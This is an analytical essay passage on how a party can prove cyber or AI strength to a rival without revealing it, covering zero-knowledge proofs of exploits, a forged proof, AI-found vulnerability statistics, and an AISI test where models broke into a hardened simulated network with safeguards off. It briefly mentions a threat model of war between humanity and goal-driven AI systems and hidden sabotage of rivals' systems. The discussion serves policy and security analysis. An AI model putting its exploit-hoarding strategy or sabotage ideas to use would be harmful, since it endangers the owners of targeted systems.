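Hashes could also help with a weakness in Neuman and Poznansky's proposal to burn one exploit as a sign of others. In that proposal, the sender chooses which exploit to give up and may not have another. B could instead publish 100 hashes and let A choose five for it to open. If only half of the 100 documents described real flaws, the chance that all five chosen did would be about 3 percent. A would have to watch for the same flaw appearing under several hashes, which can happen even by accident. Anthropic lowered some of its published totals in November 2026 after finding many duplicates among its own reports. B would also need to know of enough flaws in A's systems to spare five.

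### Convincing someone without telling them anything else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend wants to convince him that their colours differ without telling him which ball is which. The man holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. She can answer correctly every time if the colours differ. Otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

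The man still doesn't know which ball is red. He already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written the whole series of questions and correct answers himself. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing beyond the fact being proved, if the verifier could have produced a realistic imitation of the conversation without the prover. For the same reason, the man's notes wouldn't convince a third person. This may be useful to B, which could prove its strength to A without giving A anything that would convince C and D.

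It is possible to prove possession without revealing the method for every claim that a computer could check quickly given the right evidence. "I know an input that breaks this program" is such a claim, because a computer can check the input by running the program on it.

The prover can build the proof by sealing every number in the calculation. The seals work like hash commitments, except that the two sides can add sealed numbers without opening them. To prove that it knows two numbers that add up to 12, the prover seals both, the two sides add the seals, and the prover opens only the total. The verifier can't tell whether the numbers were 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. Multiplication needs an extra check, in which the verifier uses a random number to test each product. A prover who had sealed a wrong product would have to guess that number to escape detection. Additions and multiplications can express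 any step a computer takes, so a prover can in principle run a whole program on sealed numbers.

### From an exploit to a proof

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, describe a tool that does this for ordinary software. It needs the program's source code, which both sides can see, and a secret input that exploits a flaw. The process has four steps:

1. The tool translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer.
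2. The prover runs the program on the secret input and records the state of this computer after every instruction.
3. The tool produces a long list of additions and multiplications that check the record. They come out right only if each state follows from the one before, the memory always returns what the program last stored there, and the program at some point makes a forbidden move, such as writing outside the memory it has reserved.
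4. The prover seals the record and proves that it passes all the checks.

The checks also have to stop a prover from inventing a flaw. Some memory errors appear only when the program's data is in certain places in memory, so Cheesecloth lets the prover choose where the data goes. A dishonest prover could make two blocks of memory overlap, release one, and then claim the program misused the released block when it was using the other. Cheesecloth therefore accepts only arrangements in which the blocks can't overlap.

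Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on flaws in GRIT, FFmpeg and OpenSSL that were already public and had fixes. GRIT converts images for the Game Boy Advance games console, FFmpeg processes video, and OpenSSL protects internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw, known as Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

| | GRIT | FFmpeg | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of program, in instructions | 3,000 | 24,000 | 340,000 |
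| Steps needed to show the flaw | 5,000 | 79,000 | 1.3 million |
| Multiplications in the proof | 27 million | 673 million | 17 billion |
| Running time | 3 min 40 s | 1 h 22 min | 36 h 45 min |
| Data exchanged | 845 MB | 19 GB | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL proof covered about ten steps a second on a 128-core machine, whereas an ordinary processor can run a billion or more. Both sides could openly run the part of the program that comes before the secret input matters, which reduced the proof from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. Proofs of this length are slow but practical for a government with a few days to spare. The technology has since improved, and Google's 2026 proof covered a calculation of several billion steps.

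DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes a demonstration closer to B's problem. A team supported by DARPA, the American military research agency that also funded Cheesecloth, locked a smart lock, threw away the key and opened the lock with an exploit. The team then proved that the exploit worked without revealing it. An owner would care more about this proof than about proof of a crashed program, because it concerned control of a real device.

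A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement being proved, which may itself contain clues. Each Cheesecloth statement named the program, the kind of error, and an upper limit on the number of steps. The FFmpeg statement was about decoding a GIF, so a verifier would have known to look at the GIF code. Cuéllar and colleagues rejected a faster method because it would have revealed every instruction the program ran, leading the verifier to the flaw. They also noted the need for a formal measure of how much a statement gives away.

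### Google's secret circuit

The Cheesecloth tests used old flaws, so nobody had a reason to search for the hidden answer. Google's proof in March 2026 concerned a new discovery. Bitcoin and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break by working out private keys from public ones. Nobody has built such a computer, and how soon someone could depends partly on how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, the attack requires. The attack's speed depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of operation.

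Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The previous design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits as the new versions. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could carry out the new attack in minutes. Earlier estimates of the physical qubits needed were nearly 20 times as high.

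The team kept its circuits (the exact sequences of operations) secret because it thought they might help attackers and because replacing the cryptography would take a long time. But it wanted to warn people who might otherwise wait too long. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the result in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* and pointed out that an unsupported claim could damage a cryptocurrency just by frightening its users. A zero-knowledge proof let the team support its claim without publishing the circuits. Google had discussed the matter with the American government, and it urged other research teams to follow its example.

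The proof covers only the most computationally demanding step of the attack, which adds two points on the elliptic curve. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and tests it on 9,024 inputs. The circuit is meant for a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can simulate the operations used in this step. Google then proved that the program had accepted a circuit with a particular hash.

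Google could have cheated by choosing test inputs that a faulty circuit handled correctly, so the program uses a hash function to generate the inputs from the circuit. Changing the circuit changes the inputs unpredictably. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>9024</sup>, or about 2<sup>−130</sup>. That is too small for someone to succeed by altering a bad circuit repeatedly until one version passes.

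The cost of the whole attack follows from the cost of this step. The attack performs 28 such additions, each with three table lookups that take 65,536 gates apiece. For the version with fewer qubits, the proof gives a limit of 2.7 million gates per addition, and

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the announced 90 million.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, a critique by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof does not check the full attack or the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Outsiders could verify a claim that Google had chosen, but they couldn't study the circuit, improve it or look for errors in its design. Symbolic Software called for independent teams to reproduce the result.

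### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of an apparently better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had found bugs in Google's checking program and had made no advance in quantum computing.

The program assumed that every operation in the circuit had a valid code number. Trail of Bits used invalid numbers to make it carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The program also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. If all three are the same, the gate erases the qubit, which a real quantum gate can't do. Being able to erase qubits made the circuit much easier to design. The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit actually had about six million of these gates. Experts would have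 been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but the same trick could have produced a more believable number.

Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. The cryptography also worked, because the forged proof correctly showed that the checking program had accepted something. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge systems move trust rather than eliminate it, in this case from quantum computing experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software.

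Two hostile governments would find this harder to resolve. If B wrote the checking program, it could deliberately leave a bug in it. If A wrote the program, B would have to make sure the public output didn't give clues about the exploit. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published its code and good instructions. A and B should therefore at least both be able to inspect the code, and neither should rush into agreeing to use it.

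### Two months of secrecy

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June 2026, gives complete designs that use slightly more qubits and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Its publication ended the secrecy after two months. It also provided the independent reproduction that Symbolic Software had wanted, which is good evidence that Google's claim was true.

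Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, wasn't surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he found the improvement about a year earlier and expected to publish it as usual, but met objections, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. But four months before releasing the proof, the Google team had explained how to multiply using fewer qubits in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the step that takes the most resources when adding points on a curve. Schrottenloher combined the ideas, as anyone who had read the team's earlier papers could have done.

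The statement that Google proved may also have helped a little. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that it revealed two features of their method, including the use of a known shortcut called windowed arithmetic, but thought that neither would surprise anyone. Schrottenloher notes that Google's paper showed that the team had used the standard form of the attack, not a rival form that saves qubits but needs far more gates. He might have chosen the standard form anyway, but he knew from Google's result that it could be made efficient enough.

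Others soon improved on both designs. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the computing resources needed for the same step. By 26 July, the best entry's number of qubits times its number of gates was less than half of Google's figure. The contest task was slightly easier than Google's because one of the two points was supplied as ordinary data, but a version adapted for the real attack, with 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, also beat Google on both counts. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) records the contest's leading entry as of 12 November.

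| Circuit for one point addition | Date in 2026 | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1 June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1 June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, best score | 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Contest, leading entry | 12 November | 1,227 | 0.7 million |

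Gidney gives three reasons why he no longer thinks such proofs are the right way to announce research of this kind:

- **Attention.** Announcing a solution and refusing to share it makes people curious. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.
- **Knowing that a solution exists.** The statistician George Dantzig solved two famous open problems because he mistook them for homework. People search harder, and in better places, when they know there is something to find.
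- **Coercion.** The proof hides the secret but identifies who has it. If quantum computers able to use the circuit already existed, criminals or governments would know whom to threaten.

He concludes, "We should just publish openly." The contest supports his point about attention, since he says Google's paper led directly to a challenge on this problem. But contestants could also learn from Schrottenloher's open designs, so their progress doesn't show how long Google's secret would have lasted if he had not published. The case is also unusual because the Google team had already published most of the key ideas. A method with fewer of its key ideas published might stay secret longer.

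### What B could prove to A

A zero-knowledge proof would let B show its strength in a way that a weak B can't imitate, which B can't otherwise do. Unlike conditional disclosure, the proof doesn't depend on a promise from A. B will still lose some strength if A responds by searching for the flaw.

Let *f* be the chance that A finds and repairs the flaw before the two sides settle. If they split the saving from peace equally, B gets 70 when the flaw survives and 30 when it doesn't, for an average of 70 − 40*f*. Fighting without revealing anything is worth 60 to B, so B should offer the proof only if *f* is below one quarter.

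All of Gidney's reasons raise *f*. A will put more people to work on the problem, those people will know that a flaw exists, and A's spies will know what to look for. A is also better placed than Google's competitors were, because the flaw is in A's own software.

Naming the flawed program may do the most damage. Suppose A's air defences use 40 programs, A has time to examine two of them thoroughly, and a thorough examination of the flawed program finds the flaw half the time. Without a clue, A has a 2.5 percent chance of finding it. If B's proof names the program, the chance rises to 50 percent, and B would have done better to keep quiet and fight.

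B could try to prove a vaguer statement, that it knows an input that breaks at least one of the 40 programs. A would then know little more about where to search than it did before the proof. But the proof would convince A of B's strength only if losing any one of the 40 programs would cripple A's defences. A party in Lindsey's model with many possible targets could use the same kind of proof. Cuéllar and colleagues mention a protocol that handles such either-or statements efficiently, though its developers had tested it only on fragments of up to 50 lines of code.

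B also needs a copy of the software. Google could test its circuit against a public mathematical standard, and Cheesecloth worked with public source code, but A keeps its air defence software secret. By offering a proof about it, B would admit that it had stolen a copy, which might expose a spy or a break-in. A would have to confirm that the copy matched the version in use, and both sides would have to agree on how to represent the equipment around it. (Cheesecloth replaces the operating system with a simplified substitute.)

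Even a perfect proof about the software wouldn't establish how much the exploit improves B's chance of winning. It would show that B knows a harmful input, but not that B can get this input into A's network, or that A couldn't restart its radars an hour later.

Plans and weapons are harder still to prove, because someone would have to write a program that tests whether they work. To prove that its plan for the war of 1904 was good, Japan would have needed a war simulation that Russia accepted. Even a simulation made in good faith can be as wrong as the American casualty forecasts before the Gulf War. If B proved that its plan wins 70 percent of the time in a simulation, A would still have to decide whether to trust the simulation.

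Window's performance might have been easier to express as a claim to be proved. Britain could in theory have proved that it knew of a light object whose echo looked like a bomber's in an agreed model of German radar. But German engineers reading that claim would have learned that the weapon worked by creating false echoes, which was nearly the whole secret. The model also could not have shown how quickly German controllers would stop guiding fighters to individual bombers. Such a proof could not help with an ambush at all, because it would reveal that there was one.

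If these proofs become practical only for software, they may hurt parties whose strength lies in a plan, just as missile inspections hurt a B whose strength was a secret flaw.

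## How AI changes the value of secret exploits

B could show A an exploit and then find another, instead of proving that it has one without revealing it. Showing an exploit weakens B if it relies on a fixed stock of them, but not if it can keep finding new flaws in A's software. AI systems that search for flaws could therefore let a strong party show several exploits and stay strong.

### When B can afford to show an exploit

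A proof that might lead A to the flaw was worth offering only if A had less than a one-in-four chance of finding and repairing it in time. The same calculation applies to showing A the exploit outright. If the two sides split the gains from peace equally, B benefits from showing the exploit when it has more than a three-in-four chance of replacing it before a war would begin.

A stock of spare exploits works just as well until it runs out. Either way, A has to believe that B can replace the exploit it shows. One exploit is poor evidence for that, since a weak B might have bought it. A could get better evidence by writing a new program and asking B to break it. B can't have stockpiled an exploit for a new program, so success would be evidence that B can produce them. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak, and that a strong B would always pass but a weak B would pass only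 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that B is weak to 0.06 / 0.46, or 13 percent. A then makes the generous offer. The test program can be unrelated to the radars, so B may pass without revealing anything that helps A repair them.

The test is less informative if a weak B can rent the same AI system as a strong one. It also shows only that B can find flaws in programs like the one A wrote.

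### From candidate flaw to patch

The largest public record of software flaws found by AI is the Anthropic dashboard, which covers those that Claude models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | A model has found what may be a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm has tried to reproduce it |
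| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm has judged it to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The software's maintainers have received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers have responded |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers have released a fix |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. Only 1,862 reports came through the firms, which had confirmed more than three times that many flaws. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

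*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, complained that outsiders couldn't tell how often Claude Mythos mistook sound code for flawed code. The dashboard partly answers this, because the firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidate flaws they reviewed. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and the programme gives priority to the most serious ones, so the rest may be less reliable.

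For 4,458 of the reported flaws, or 88 percent, Anthropic knew of no fix. Anyone who already had an exploit for one of them had probably lost nothing yet. The other 629 had patches, but owners still had to install them. This counts against the claim that disclosing a flaw makes an exploit for it useless.

It is weaker evidence about B, though. Some of the reports were only days old, and maintainers will decide that some of the flaws aren't worth fixing. Many maintainers also have few resources and a long list of reports. If B reveals a single flaw in A's air defences, A can put its best engineers on it that afternoon. But if B reveals a hundred and A can repair five a week, fixing them all will take twenty weeks. If B can find flaws in bulk, it could keep some of them usable by revealing more than A can fix, although A would start with the most dangerous.

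A could also use AI to repair the flaws, but so far this seems to work less well than using it to find them. *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap*, a report on a security conference by the research firm Forrester, describes a study by the software company 1Password of patches written by language models. Only 26 percent of the patches removed the flaw completely without changing the program's intended behavior. More than half left at least one way to exploit the flaw, introduced a new one, or both.

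A flaw must still be turned into an exploit, and most of the 37,966 candidates may never be. But models have also improved at this step. Schneier's essay reports that Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous leading model produced two.

### A thousand flaws in Linux

Groups other than Anthropic are also looking for software flaws. Yan Shoshitaishvili, a professor at Arizona State University, gave a keynote at the same conference about doing so with undergraduate students. According to the security site WeLiveSecurity, their benchmark was a newspaper report that Mythos had found 479 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

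| What the students used | Flaws found in the kernel |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPT models | About 300 |
| Three GPT models, with workflows similar to those used with Mythos | About 600 |
| The same approach, with training on the properties of known flaws | About 1,000 |

The team soon found flaws faster than it could report them, because for each one it did detailed research and proposed a fix.

Some of the ability to produce exploits evidently comes from how people use a model, which others can copy. A university group beat the published figure for a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. This limits what B gains from being able to produce exploits. B keeps this ability when it shows A an exploit, but it may lose its advantage once A learns to search the same way, because B then has a competitor, like the steel engineer in Arrow's paradox.

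The number of flaws expected on both lists depends on how many there are to find. Biologists use the same principle to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If the kernel contains *K* flaws that such systems can find, all equally easy to find, then independent lists of 479 and 1,000 should have 479 × 1,000 / *K* flaws in common.

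| Findable flaws in the kernel (*K*) | Expected overlap | Chance that a flaw on the list of 479 is also on the list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 240 | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 48 | 10 percent |
| 50,000 | 10 | 2 percent |

Real overlaps would be larger, because some flaws are easier to find and similar models probably find the same easy ones. Still, a producer of exploits would hope for a large *K*. B could then easily replace an exploit it had shown, and A's own search would rarely find the ones B had kept.

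*K* can also fall. WeLiveSecurity suggests that AI might eventually find all the old flaws, while developers use the same tools to remove flaws from new software before releasing it, but acknowledges that this may be misplaced optimism. Another of Shoshitaishvili's results is evidence against this prospect. Forrester reports that he described attempts to rewrite important software libraries in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors, and that the bugs did not disappear.

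### A test on a network nobody had seen

In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. This comes close to the test A might set for B.

AISI had spent five months building the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no valid account. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research department's computers.

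| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

The result showed what the models could do without revealing an obvious way to stop them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes their methods only in general terms. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and knowledge of how operating systems work. A government reading this would learn that it should worry about its networks, but not which program to repair. Even a full record of the attack would reveal less than showing A a flaw in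 its own radars, because the target company was fictional. The record could still reveal techniques that work against real Windows networks, since the simulated network ran Windows.

A weak party couldn't easily fake this result, because AISI designed the network and ran the test. B could similarly ask a neutral institute to test its system on a network resembling A's. A would then have to judge how closely that network resembled its own.

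On that point, the AISI test had several limitations, most of which Zorz lists. No people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thought a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results.

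Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its success rate was 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 percent in evasion tests, up from 51 percent. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, AI is helping attackers replace exploits much more than it is helping them use exploits unnoticed.

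A company can also announce an ability without demonstrating any particular attack. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Because this criterion concerns the ability to produce exploits, a model would still meet it after its owner had reported every exploit the model had found so far. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

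### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

AI may also shorten the life of secret exploits. In spring 2026, members of an open-source security mailing list discussed this in a thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. They considered whether developers should still keep a flaw under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while they prepare a fix, if a language model had found it.

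Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued that developers should treat a flaw found with an AI model as already public, because anyone who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer. The next person to find it may send the developers a duplicate report, or criminals may use it while the developers are still keeping it secret. Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, supported this argument, observing that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

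One participant, writing from a sales address under the name ROI AI, doubted all this, having seen little evidence of duplicates. The participant had sent a dozen or so reports to a major project, and nobody had called them duplicate or invalid. Bachmeyer replied that the maintainers who handle reports know better, and that many of them no longer answer bad AI-generated ones. The reply is persuasive because one person's unanswered reports are weak evidence of what else a project receives. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had also complained in May that most bugs found by AI were duplicates, according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*.

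These are still impressions from a few overworked projects. Bagnall's third is more than twice the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found in older records. Both figures are roughly the share of reported flaws with more than one reporter, not the share of secret flaws that outsiders find each year. If searchers kept finding flaws at a constant pace, that yearly rate would be about 80 percent if all of Samba's duplicates arrived within 90 days of the first report, and 18 percent if they took two years. Reported flaws are also likely to be easier to find than the ones that attackers keep secret.

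The yearly rate matters a great deal to anyone who holds a stock of exploits. The figures below are for a holder with 30. The lowest rate is close to the typical year in the RAND study, the middle rate follows from the study's average exploit lifetime, and the highest is only an illustration.

| Share of exploits lost each year | Time until half are gone | Left after five years | Needed each year to keep 30 |
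|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 11 years | 22 | 2 |
| 13.5 percent | 4.8 years | 15 | 4 |
| One third | 1.7 years | 4 | 10 |

If 6 percent of its exploits expire each year, a government could collect them for a decade and then rely on that stock for another. If a third expire each year, it has to make ten new ones a year to maintain a stock of 30. AI therefore makes cyber strength depend more on producing exploits, both by making new ones easier to find and by making old ones expire sooner.

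B also loses less by revealing an exploit when exploits expire faster. If 6 percent expire each year, the exploit B gives up would have lasted another 17 years on average, compared with three years if a third expire. But exploits may also become cheaper for weak parties. Risky Bulletin quotes an April forecast by the security company Manifest Cyber that the market for zero-days would grow and prices would fall.

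### What a hint is worth

Two security companies tried to measure rediscovery directly by asking older public models to find flaws that Mythos had already found. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that the models often could. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of five models could find either of two such flaws without very revealing hints. Both companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The table gives the number of runs in which the main finding was at least largely correct.

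| Test | Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, whole file | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep, flawed function only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Semgrep, flawed function only | GPT-5.4 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Vidoc, whole file in pieces | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vidoc, whole file in pieces | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

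Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. In its first test, Semgrep gave the model a whole file and judged its main finding. In the second, the model saw only the function that contained the flaw, which is a strong hint. Even then, Opus gave a complete explanation of the OpenBSD flaw only once. Vidoc asked the model to divide the file into pieces and then gave each piece to a separate copy. The copy that found the FreeBSD flaw was given piece 30 of 42, which was fewer than 60 lines long. That is almost as narrow as Semgrep's second test, but the model had chosen the pieces itself, and other copies examined the rest of the file.

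Vidoc's procedure therefore replaced one hint with more computation but kept the other hint that both companies gave, which was the right file. An attacker or defender without hints would have to search every file. Vidoc's scans cost less than $30 per file, so scanning a program with 10,000 files would cost less than $300,000, which a government could afford. Checking the results would be harder, because every piece of sound code could trigger a false alarm. Semgrep makes this objection to reproductions in general, and Vidoc also concludes that checking the output is the real difficulty.

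Models do even better with stronger hints. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by the security company AISLE in which all eight models caught the FreeBSD flaw when given the relevant code. Semgrep points out that AISLE's prompts also described how the flaws worked. The test shows that a model can recognise a flaw, which is a different task from discovering it.

All three companies sell security products, and the tests were small and used models that are now out of date. Newer models may need fewer hints, so the models' failures in these tests are poor evidence that a secret is safe today.

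Hints matter to B because disclosure gives them to A. When Semgrep narrowed the search from a file to one function, Opus went from never finding the OpenBSD flaw to finding most or all of it every time. A proof of possession that named the function would have nearly the same effect as showing A the exploit. The patch also gives everyone else a hint. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to work out an exploit from a patch, so if A shares its patch with allies who are slow to install it, C may learn to attack them.

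### Exploits that AI may not find

The most valuable exploits may be those that models can't yet produce. Vidoc's models only partly reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In wolfSSL, a model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what its absence made possible.

Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, expects there will always be a place for attacks that chain logic errors together. Such an attack may use a phone's features as designed, but in an order that gives the attacker control. The maker can't easily fix it, because customers need the features. Plaskett says it is an open question how well language models can find and build such chains, though other researchers have shown examples.

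The thousands of flaws in Anthropic's list also come from code that anyone can download. Outsiders who have a good model but no copy of A's air defence program can't search that program in the same way, so an old exploit for it may last for years unless A runs a model on its own code.

Slow patching also helps such exploits survive. Risky Bulletin reports that the Linux project disclosed 442 flaws in three days, most of them minor. It cites a colleague's argument that the disclosures will help few companies, because most rarely install security updates, and will mainly give attackers more flaws to use. A stock of exploits therefore lasts longer against ordinary businesses than the rate of discovery suggests.

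A model may be able to find a flaw that people have missed for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. At a discovery rate of 13.5 percent a year, only 2 percent of flaws would last that long. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Before Mythos found these flaws, an exploit for either would have seemed among the safest from discovery in any collection.

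B can show A the exploits that a model found, since A might soon find the same flaws with its own model and B can probably find more. If there are still exploits that only skilled people can find, B has good reason to keep those secret, because they are harder to replace.

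## Whether advanced AI would hold its strength in secret forms

An advanced AI system, or the company or government that owns it, might bring strengths other than exploits to a dispute. The system may be more capable than any other. Its owner may know better ways to train AI, have a strategy that beats an opponent's systems, or have hidden a way to sabotage them. An opponent that learned about these strengths could undo some of them far more easily than others.

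### Showing ability on unrelated problems

Suppose B's advantage is an AI system that is better than A's at almost everything. A can choose a hard mathematical problem and ask B for a proof. B could not produce one with a weak system, A can check it, and it would not help A defend its radars. General ability is therefore more like B's missiles than like the flaw in A's software, because B can demonstrate it without showing A how to counter it.

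Showing the system still has disadvantages for B. A learns that such a system is possible and may spend more on building one. If B lets A use the system freely, A can also train its own system on the answers. And if B's system is improving quickly, A may decide to attack before it improves further. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats such shifts in power as a likely cause of war between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. A demonstration that A believes could therefore make such a war more likely.

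A also needs to know B's chance of winning, which is not the same as B's ability to solve problems. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. A war with AI systems might be fought mainly over computer networks, with no earlier wars to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on machines, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

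Some of these difficulties would also keep an AI system from knowing its own strength. If some strong AI systems can't tell how strong they are, weak ones can stay silent and be mistaken for them, like the managers with bad news in Dye's model, so A can't treat silence as a sign of weakness.

### What the loss figures revealed

OpenAI and Anthropic recently published their models' pretraining loss, which measures the models' ability but reveals little about how the companies built them. OpenAI's figures appeared on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Anthropic's appeared twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief scientist, Kaplan (2026).

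In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. This loss does not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for doing tasks well.

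The figures below are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
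| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses do not show which company is ahead. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that each company tested its models on its own data, and that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token.

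Nobody can build GPT-6.2 Astra from the number 0.761, so publishing it kept nearly all of OpenAI's method secret. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The figures do contain a hint about the method. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) infers from them that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining. Pretraining then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

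After OpenAI published, a rival that had given up on pretraining would know there was something to find, which is one of the dangers Gidney saw in announcing a secret result. But the hint can't have helped Anthropic much, because its own loss had already fallen from 0.279 to 0.250 by April 2026, seven months before the publication.

### Kaplan's objections

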